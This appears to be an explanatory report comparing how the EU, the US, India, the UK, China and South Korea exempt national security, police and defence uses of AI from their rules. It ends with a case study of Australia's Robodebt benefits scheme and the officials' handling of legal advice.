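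Both laws exclude national security, but the EU's Court of Justice has read that exclusion narrowly. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, explains the case law in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court considered laws that made telecoms companies keep data about their customers. It held that the exclusion covers only what a state does without involving private companies, so EU law applies when a government makes companies help.

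Vogiatzoglou concludes that EU data protection law still applies when an intelligence service uses AI to analyse data collected by a company or a police force. That seems to go further than the ruling, which mainly concerned how the companies stored data and handed it over, rather than what an agency did with it afterwards. Even if that conclusion is correct, data protection law can't replace the AI Act for systems that don't handle personal data, such as one that detects tanks in satellite images.

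The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention's rules apply to public authorities and companies acting for them, while each country chooses how to address the risks from other companies. Article 3 exempts national defence. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law.

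Vogiatzoglou finds the national security exclusion hard to justify, because the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has no such exclusion. A person harmed by an exempt system could still bring a human rights case against the state, but only if they knew the system existed.

### One face-matching system with three users

Suppose a company sells software that compares the faces in a live video with a list of wanted people. A shop, a police force and an intelligence service all buy it. Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, the three buyers would have very different obligations.

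| | Shop looking for known shoplifters | Police looking for a suspect | Intelligence service protecting national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live matching in public places | outside the Act's ban | banned, with exceptions | outside the Act |
| Permission for each live use | none under the Act | from a judge or independent authority | none under the Act |
| Rights assessment under the Act | no | yes | no |
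| Registration of its use | none | non-public section of the EU database | none |
| Informing people | yes, if the system helps to make decisions about them | under police data protection rules, which allow some secrecy | no duty under the Act |
| Main data protection law | GDPR | Law Enforcement Directive | national law, and possibly EU law |

The ban on live facial recognition covers only law enforcement, so it does not apply to the shop, but the GDPR may still prohibit the shop from using the system. The GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or a specific exception applies, and a shop can hardly get valid consent from everyone who walks in. The AI Act would also require the shop to follow the supplier's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the shop ran the system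 on behalf of the police, the ban would apply, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do for the police.

The police have the longest list of duties under the Act, although much of their paperwork is hidden from the public. The intelligence service has no duties under the Act, even though it uses the same software. It still benefits from some of the Act's protections, because the supplier must make the product accurate and secure enough to sell to the other two customers. It would lose that benefit if it ordered a version for national security only, because the Act wouldn't apply to that version.

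The service's exemption depends on how it uses the software. If it used the software to help police find a burglar, the Act would apply to that search. An outsider would struggle to discover this use, because nothing in the Act requires the service to record a change of purpose.

### How governments negotiated the exceptions

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), a report for the journalism group Investigate Europe, draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings where EU governments' ambassadors negotiated the regulation. On November 18, 2022, France's representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France.

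Many governments already wanted what France was defending. The Council's negotiating position, agreed on the same day, exempted military, defence and national security systems, according to Agence Europe. The European Parliament resisted more strongly. A Parliament source who took part in the talks told Maggiore and colleagues, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

Governments turned to the police exceptions in the autumn of 2023. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted to allow live facial recognition for more crimes than the 16 in the final Act. Greece demanded that prisons and border zones be explicitly excluded from the ban. Under recital 19, prisons and border control areas don't count as publicly accessible places, so the ban doesn't apply there. Denmark thought any ban on emotion recognition should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.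 The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia were also critical of extending bans to law enforcement.

Some governments gave operational reasons. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". France wrote that police should be able to search for someone by a visible sign of religious or political belief, such as a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. France also warned that companies might move to parts of the world where fundamental rights played no role.

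The final talks began on December 6, 2023, and the two sides reached an informal agreement on December 9, according to European Sources Online. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators began discussing the bans at 6 a.m., after working through the night. The official thought they had at least secured authorisation by an independent national authority.

The documents are good evidence of what governments asked for, but the article sometimes overstates what they got. For example, it warns that police with national security concerns could freely use AI surveillance at climate protests. Recital 24 makes that doubtful, because the Act still applies when police use AI for law enforcement or public security. A government would have to argue that the surveillance served only national security.

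Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer quoted in the article, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect, because national laws and constitutions still protect people's rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, is less reassured. She points out that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that the people affected often lack the power to complain or don't expect anyone to take them seriously.

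### Is the national security exclusion lawful?

Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with the Court of Justice's 2020 ruling. The court distinguished between what governments do alone and what they do through companies, but the Act exempts both. Because the court was interpreting the limits of EU law under the treaties, which rank above ordinary legislation, it could later narrow the exclusion. She notes that member states responded to the ruling in 2021 by trying to put almost the same wording into a proposed privacy law.

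The governments defend the exemption first by citing the EU treaties, which make national security "the sole responsibility" of each member state. Recital 24 of the Council of the EU's text cites this along with the special nature and operational needs of security work. For military AI, it adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for decisions about lethal force. These reasons are strongest for weapons and intelligence operations, which most countries already regulate through separate laws and which the Act's product safety rules were not designed to cover.

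A good reply to Vogiatzoglou's argument is that the 2020 ruling was about companies that EU law already covered, and governments couldn't escape that law just by invoking national security. It doesn't follow that the EU must extend every new law to companies that work for armies and intelligence services. Lawmakers can normally decide what a law covers, so the ruling probably gives the court a reason to interpret the exclusion strictly rather than to strike it down.

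Secrecy is a separate argument for the exemption, though recital 24 doesn't mention it by name. Secrecy justifies keeping an intelligence service's tools off a public list. But the Act already protects police secrets with a non-public register and limits on what police must report, so lawmakers had a way to keep secrets without removing every duty. Governments could object that even a restricted register would let officials in Brussels see their most sensitive tools. A national body with security clearance could avoid that problem, but the Act doesn't require one.

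Where the exclusion ends may matter more than whether it is legal. In the 2020 ruling, the court defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. The Act covers public security, which EU law defines in very similar terms. The court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. A developer can't apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

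Vogiatzoglou expects the exclusion to be limited in practice because intelligence agencies often depend on commercial developers. A developer that also sells to the police would have to build a separate version to avoid the Act, which she thinks may not be profitable. The exclusion could therefore serve "more as a power play" than as something states use. Her prediction is less convincing for companies that sell only to armies and intelligence agencies, since they would need only one version.

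A dispute in Hungary could test the limits of the national security exemption. In 2025 the government criminalised participation in Pride events and allowed facial recognition against protesters, which may breach Article 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. Attending a march is not one of the 16 crimes for which police may use live facial recognition. Three civil liberties groups urged the Commission to take legal action against Hungary. The government had not invoked national security when the article appeared. If it did, the Commission would have to show that policing a Pride march is not a national security matter before it could enforce the ban.

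## What do the United States and other countries exempt?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Congress requires the White House to issue guidance on how federal agencies use AI, and requires agencies to list their uses. But the president and the White House budget office, OMB, set the detailed rules through instructions to the rest of the executive branch. A president can replace these rules without a vote in Congress, and agencies mostly check their own compliance.

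Some other countries put more of their rules in statutes, which makes exemptions harder to change but not necessarily narrower. India's data protection act, for example, lets the central government exempt a whole agency from every duty in the act by publishing a notice.

### The rules for civilian agencies

In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB director Russell Vought told agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply minimum safeguards to its riskiest uses. The memorandum replaced a Biden administration one that was barely a year old.

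The safeguards apply to "high-impact" uses, where AI is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects, even if a human makes the final decision. The memorandum presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, detecting benefit fraud and diagnosing patients.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

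- test the system before deploying it
- write an impact assessment, and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system review it
- monitor the system for faults and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public give feedback, "where appropriate"

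Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. But Brookings found that most high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the risk information OMB requires.

The Biden memorandum set more requirements for AI that affects rights. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) lists the duties that Vought dropped, which include assessing a system's effect on equity, notifying people who are negatively affected and letting people opt out of AI-enabled decisions. Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right to appeal, because people who don't know that AI influenced a decision are unlikely to challenge its role.

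An agency can avoid the seven practices in three ways. It can decide that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision, as agencies did for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. It can run the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration. Or it can obtain a waiver, on the grounds that following a practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

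The agency's chief AI officer approves pilots and waivers but also has the job of promoting AI. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who should no longer be "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The memorandum also encourages agencies to let the officials responsible for a project's results decide whether to accept its risks. This is a clear role conflict, because an official who wants a project to succeed can decide which safeguards it needs.

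A reasonable argument for the arrangement is that a chief AI officer is more likely than an outsider to know when a safeguard would do harm, such as when switching off an old fraud detector for testing would stop payments. The memorandum also bars the officer from delegating waiver decisions and requires the officer to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of any decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. These checks make abuse easier to notice, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone outside the agency to approve a waiver first.

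### Where the civilian rules stop

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. By statute, these are systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work, along with others critical to military or intelligence missions. Routine administrative systems such as payroll don't count as mission-critical. The agency that runs a system normally decides whether it meets the definition.

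The intelligence agencies have a broader exemption than the Pentagon. OMB only encourages them to follow the seven practices, even for an unclassified hiring tool. The Pentagon doesn't have to list its AI uses, but it must still follow the practices for a hiring tool outside a national security system. The public would struggle to check whether it did, because the tool wouldn't appear in the inventory.

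If the Department of Homeland Security used a model to score asylum applications, memorandum M-25-21 would presume that this use is high-impact, so the department would have to test the model and assess its effects. If the department moved the same model into a national security system to combine its scores with classified intelligence, the memorandum would no longer apply, even though the applicants would have just as much at stake.

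### The Biden security memorandum

Until June 2026, a separate set of rules would have applied to that model. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, along with a framework for AI in national security systems. The framework had its own high-impact category and minimum practices, but unlike M-25-21 it also prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to:

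- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion
- infer someone's emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting staff
- infer someone's religion, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone
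- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without a sufficient warning
- remove human control from the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Some of these prohibitions added little to existing law, since an agency may not unlawfully suppress speech with or without AI. Others went further. For example, no general federal statute stops an intelligence agency from using AI to read emotions or requires a human to make every final immigration decision. Congress adopted a similar principle on nuclear weapons as a statement of policy in the defense act for 2025, so that commitment doesn't depend entirely on the framework.

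### What NSPM-11 changed

On June 5, 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four pillars:

| Pillar | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Adoption | make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay" |
| Adaptation | adapt commercial and open-source AI, or build their own where commercial products don't fit |
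| Assurance | test systems and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
| Accountability | follow the law, avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and hold leaders responsible |

The memorandum also contains demands on suppliers, including that no company be able to switch off a system the military depends on.

The administration argues that earlier rules slowed adoption and left agencies dependent on single suppliers while rival countries developed military AI with little concern for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption as compatible with responsible use. Some outsiders agreed. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum's call for updated military policies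 and more technical staff.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights, whereas the Biden framework set out concrete steps. EPIC is also concerned that one passage on privacy and civil liberties refers only to "American citizens", because the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the country. A presidential memorandum can't remove those protections, but it can influence which ones agencies pay attention to.

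NSPM-11's ban on surveillance illustrates EPIC's point, because it forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which was already forbidden. The ban doesn't settle whether an agency may use AI to combine location data, social media posts and travel records, so the agency will have to ask its own lawyers.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, two former officials disagree about how much has changed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees "more continuity than change". He argues that both administrations wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI, though he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees a larger change in who does the testing. NSM-25 sent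 frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing into the national security agencies.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, finds NSPM-11 more cautious than Trump's earlier policies because it requires rigorous testing, whereas the earlier directives emphasised removing barriers. This is compatible with EPIC's criticism, because the memorandum is stricter than Trump's previous policy about checking that systems work, but less specific than Biden's about what agencies may do with them.

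The assurance requirements also serve the military's own interests. A commander doesn't want a targeting system that fails or that an enemy can manipulate, so the Pentagon has good reason to test for those faults. It has less reason to test for harm to outsiders, such as a traveller whom a system wrongly flags as a threat. Yet under NSPM-11, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the director of national intelligence draft the standard test methods for models that their own agencies will use.

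### Accountability through the chain of command

NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for meeting its legal obligations. This helps because a named commander can't blame the software, and superiors can discipline or dismiss someone who ignores the rules. Britain's Military Aviation Authority uses personal responsibility in a similar way, but in Britain a separate regulator also inspects the unit.

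Supervision by a commander's superiors is a weak check because they usually want the same mission to succeed, and they have little reason to punish a use of AI they approve of. As is standard in presidential directives, the memorandum creates no right that people outside the government can enforce in court. Someone harmed by the system could still sue under the Constitution or another law, if they could show what had happened.

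Nguyen wants Congress to write the main rules into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A statute would outlast the administration, and Congress could give courts or inspectors a role in enforcing it. So far Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to regulate itself. According to LawAI's summary, the defense act for 2026 requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks.

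### What happened to the 90-day deadlines?

NSPM-11 ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, all due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026.

The governance policy matters most for replacing the Biden framework. The OMB director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for national security systems, are responsible for writing it. NSPM-11 directs them to stay as close to M-25-21 as is appropriate, which could bring back testing and impact assessments. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses, so even a complete copy wouldn't restore Biden's bans. NSPM-11 doesn't require them to publish the policy, and the annex is secret, so the public may not be able to tell whether either one fills the gap.

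The autonomous weapons directive, number 3000.09, is public. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. According to War on the Rocks, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before development and again before use, in addition to the normal checks. The Pentagon also requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

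That wording doesn't require a human to approve each attack, although officials sometimes suggest it does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the directive "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop. The War on the Rocks article calls having a human in the loop a requirement "that doesn't even exist". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

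The directive also has an exemption, which lets senior officials waive the extra reviews. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises this provision. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Section 1061 of the 2026 defense act now requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about each waiver, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

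In a letter of June 12, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, questioned whether the Pentagon had analysed the risks of changing the directive on a 90-day deadline (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American or allied troops, or on civilians in countries that host US bases, and that those countries might then restrict access. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) adds that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive, which makes it hard to judge how much protection a revision might remove.

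There were also good reasons for an update. Horowitz thought one was already coming and made sense given how fast the technology was changing. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions while keeping its basic structure. Crowell & Moring (2026) wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* that the revision could radically change how the United States approaches AI-enabled warfare.

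The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to expand the programmes that the directive is supposed to control. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons to begin operating by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't grant the command new powers, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

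Congress may settle part of the question. A Senate committee approved a defense bill that would put rules on autonomous weapons into statute, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version says less about them. If the Senate's rules become law, a future defense secretary won't be able to remove them by reissuing a directive.

### Do state frontier laws reach government models?

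California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. The main duties in all three, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, fall on large developers. An agency that only buys a model isn't its developer, so the laws give it no safety duties.

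SB 53 still applies when a company sells its models to the government. The law treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, and the Pentagon is a third party. The developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. A version retrained for military work could therefore need its own report. The developer may remove details to protect national security, but must generally explain the type of information removed and keep the unredacted report for five years.

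California's SB 53 has two exemptions for federal work. First, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. If the military lawfully uses a model in a strike that kills more than 50 people, the deaths don't make the model a catastrophic risk under the law. The developer would still have to report some incidents, such as a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to someone's death.

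Second, the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If a contract forbade the developer from telling anyone outside the Pentagon about failures on a classified network, California's duty to report those failures probably wouldn't apply, even if the same model also ran in hospitals. The developer would still have to report failures in the hospitals. A federal agency can therefore narrow a state safety law by the way it words a contract, which the public may never see.

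The carve-outs partly reflect constitutional limits on US states, which can't directly regulate federal operations or discriminate against the federal government and its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at a former nuclear weapons site to claim compensation, because the law singled out the federal government for extra costs. A safety law that treats all large developers alike has a better chance of surviving, unless it interferes with a federal operation.

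New York's lawmakers revised the RAISE Act to bring it closer to SB 53, so similar questions are likely to arise there. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor without a security clearance could examine the developer's general safety procedures but not how a model behaves on a classified network.

None of these laws does much to control a state's own use of AI. If California's police used a frontier model to choose suspects, SB 53 would apply to the company that trained the model, but any limits on how the police used it would have to come from other laws.

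### India

India has no general AI statute, so its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is the main law that could limit how agencies use AI on people's records. Section 17 contains several exemptions for the state, which vary widely in strength.

The broadest exemption is section 17(2)(a), which lets the central government exempt any state body it names from the whole act in the interests of India's sovereignty, security, foreign relations or public order. If that body passes personal data to the central government, the central government's use of the data is also exempt, even if the department using it has not been named.

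Section 17(1)(c) removes most duties, including the need for consent, when data is used to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences. Whoever holds the data must still keep it secure. The act doesn't impose even that duty on an agency named under section 17(2)(a).

Section 17(4) applies to every public body, including those with no security role. It lets them keep data they no longer need, even if people ask them to erase it. People also can't demand a correction unless the data is used to make a decision that affects them. A welfare department could therefore keep old records indefinitely and later use them to train a model.

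Some of these exemptions are reasonable, because an agency couldn't investigate suspected terrorists if it had to ask for their consent or show them its files. But this reason better supports exemptions from particular duties than an exemption from the entire act. A 2018 draft by a committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, would have required security agencies to act under a specific law and only as far as was necessary and proportionate, but the final act has no such test.

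India's courts could still supply one. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017 and held that the state may restrict it only by law, for a legitimate aim and in a proportionate way. A person could ask a court to strike down a notice under section 17, but only by bringing a constitutional case, because the act provides no simpler appeal. Under the government's November 2025 timetable, the act's main duties and section 17 were due to take effect in May 2027.

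### The United Kingdom

Britain also lacks a general AI statute. Under its Data Protection Act 2018, public bodies and companies can disregard most data protection principles and rights when national security requires it. Similar exemptions cover defence and the intelligence services. The organisation holding the data initially decides whether it needs the exemption, and should consider the particular data involved rather than exempt everything it holds.

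A cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can sign a certificate confirming that national security requires the exemption. The certificate counts as conclusive evidence, so the data protection regulator can't dispute that the exemption is required. Certificates can describe data in general terms and apply to data that doesn't exist yet.

Anyone directly affected by a certificate can appeal to a tribunal, which can cancel it if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. An appeal succeeded at least once, in a 2001 case under an earlier version of the law. The member of parliament Norman Baker had asked the security service MI5 whether it held a file on him. MI5 relied on a certificate that let it refuse to tell anyone whether it held a file on them, without considering whether an answer would do harm. The tribunal found the certificate unreasonably wide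 and cancelled it.

The regulator must also publish a record of each certificate, although the minister can keep the text secret where publication would harm national security. Even then, people can learn that a certificate exists, which they need to know to appeal.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 widened the exemptions for police. It gave police forces a national security exemption much like the one that other bodies already had. It also lets a minister place joint work by police and an intelligence service under data rules written for the intelligence services, which are generally looser. The minister must consult the regulator first, the arrangement can last up to five years, and people directly affected can appeal. The government wanted the provision on joint work because police and intelligence officers working on the same data had to follow two sets of rules, which is a practical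 problem in counterterrorism.

The 2025 act also made it easier to use automated decisions. Police normally have to tell people about a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, and let them contest it. Police can skip these safeguards when applying them would, for example, obstruct an investigation or endanger national security, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This exemption is narrower than a certificate, because the person isn't told about the decision but keeps some protection against error.

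### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state organs (government bodies, courts and other public authorities). They may handle personal information only as far as their legal duties require. But they don't need consent, and under article 35 they don't have to inform people if they themselves judge that doing so would impede their work.

A company that seriously breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. When a state organ breaks it, article 68 instead provides for a superior body or the data protection authorities to order a correction, and for the officials responsible to be disciplined. This avoids moving public money between government accounts, but leaves much of the enforcement to bodies that may share the organ's goals.

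China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. It doesn't mention the army or police, but their internal tools also fall outside the rules because the public can't use them. A government chatbot that answers residents' questions would normally be covered. Leaving out internal tools fits the rules' main purpose, which is to control what the public can read and generate. But it also means that a model built only for a security ministry avoids the security assessment that many public chatbots need.

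Chinese citizens can sue over some administrative decisions, but the courts can't hear cases about acts of state such as national defence. The courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which also directs the security agencies. The written exemptions therefore don't show the full extent of the state's freedom, because few outsiders could enforce the duties that remain.

### South Korea

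South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and is the closest of these laws to the EU's. Article 4 excludes AI developed or used solely for national defence or national security, and leaves the definition of what qualifies to a presidential decree. The word "solely" limits the exclusion much as "exclusively" does in the EU's law. But the Korean exclusion applies to AI in general, not only AI systems, so there is less doubt about whether it covers a general-purpose model that a company builds only for the defence ministry. Such a model would probably be exempt from the act's safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

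The act gives police and other civilian bodies no general exemption. Its high-impact category includes analysing biometric data for criminal investigations and using AI for public decisions that affect citizens, such as checking who qualifies for a service. But most duties apply to organisations that develop AI or provide AI products and services, so an agency that only uses a system it bought may have few duties. The act also directs public bodies to give preference to high-impact products whose effects on people's rights have been assessed.

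### Who decides, and can a court intervene?

| Rule | What it exempts | From what | Who decides | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21, national security systems | AI in those systems | the whole memorandum | the agency running the system | none under the memorandum |
| US M-25-21, intelligence agencies | all their AI | the seven minimum practices | OMB | none under the memorandum |
| US M-25-21, waivers | a specific AI application | one or more practices | the agency's chief AI officer | none under the memorandum |
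| California SB 53 | work under federal contracts | duties that strictly conflict with the contract | the developer at first | if the state attorney general sues |
| India, section 17(2)(a) | state bodies named in a notice | the whole act | the central government | constitutional challenge |
| UK national security certificates | data described in the certificate | most data protection principles and rights | a cabinet minister or senior law officer | appeal to a tribunal |
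| China, article 35 | state organs whose work would suffer | informing people | the state organ | limited, and none for acts of state |
| China, generative AI rules | AI not offered to the public | the whole set of rules | set by the rules | limited |
| South Korea, article 4 | AI solely for defence or national security | the whole act | the president, by decree | courts can review the decree in a case |

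Only Britain has a dedicated appeal against a national security exemption. Even there, the person appealing has to suspect that the state holds data about them, and the tribunal considers only whether the minister's decision was reasonable. In the other countries, someone would usually have to challenge the exemption as part of a wider case, often without knowing which system the government had used.

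## What happened when governments automated decisions on benefits?

Benefits offices have few of the exemptions that armies and intelligence agencies have, so they show whether ordinary law restrains a government that automates decisions about its citizens. In Australia and the Netherlands, it eventually did. Courts and a regulator found that both governments had acted unlawfully, and both have paid compensation. But the Australian government spent more than four years claiming debts it had no legal right to, and Dutch officials spent more than five years unlawfully using parents' nationality to look for fraud.

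Only some of these systems were AI in the usual sense. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a fixed calculation, and the Dutch fraud detection system SyRI was, according to the government, a points system. Only the Dutch model for childcare benefits and Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city tried on welfare applications, had learned from data.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The department compared the earnings people had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office.

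The department had checked for overpayments for years, but its staff reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could ask employers for details before claiming a debt. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The government expected the budget package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. These figures come from the overview by Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led a royal commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

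Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, or confirmed only that the total was right, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the second half. She correctly reports earning nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

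| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$50 |

Averaging makes it look as if she was overpaid A$450 in each of the last 13 fortnights, so the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, even though she owes nothing. A 10% penalty would bring this to A$6,435.

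She could have corrected the mistake with payslips, but the scheme went back about five years and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Many letters also went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people got in touch, so officials could have predicted that the system would use averaging for most of the others. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online version of the scheme had debts based on averaging.

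### What officials did with the legal advice

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Ministers were advised in a February 2015 briefing that Parliament would need to change the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and the legal changes it needed.

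By March 3, the version for cabinet said no new legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it claimed that the department would assess income as before. Yet the number of planned reviews was the same and the expected savings had hardly changed. Holmes concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that officials had dropped averaging.

In early 2017, after many news stories about false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme. The ombudsman examines complaints about federal agencies and can recommend changes but can't order them. One of the Department of Social Services' own lawyers wrote a new opinion for it, saying that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but citing no statute or court case. The department gave the ombudsman this opinion but withheld the one from 2014 until the ombudsman asked for earlier advice. Officials then handed over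 the 2014 opinion with the false explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014.

The ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Staff at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had contributed a good deal to the report. Ministers then used it to answer critics.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department obeyed each ruling for the person who had appealed but kept using averaging for everyone else. It didn't appeal the rulings, though an appeal might have produced a more prominent decision. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them. In August 2018 a private law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible,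 and that department never asked for a final version.

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also agreed to consult the solicitor-general, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaging couldn't establish a debt without other evidence. The government settled the second case and stopped relying solely on averaging in November.

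The government had a legitimate reason to recover real overpayments, and an official who knew only about the ombudsman's report could have believed the scheme was lawful. The officials who misled the ombudsman cannot use that defence.

### Who paid for Robodebt?

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court judgment on Australia's Robodebt scheme, Justice Murphy wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had already promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and the judge approved a further settlement of about A$112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

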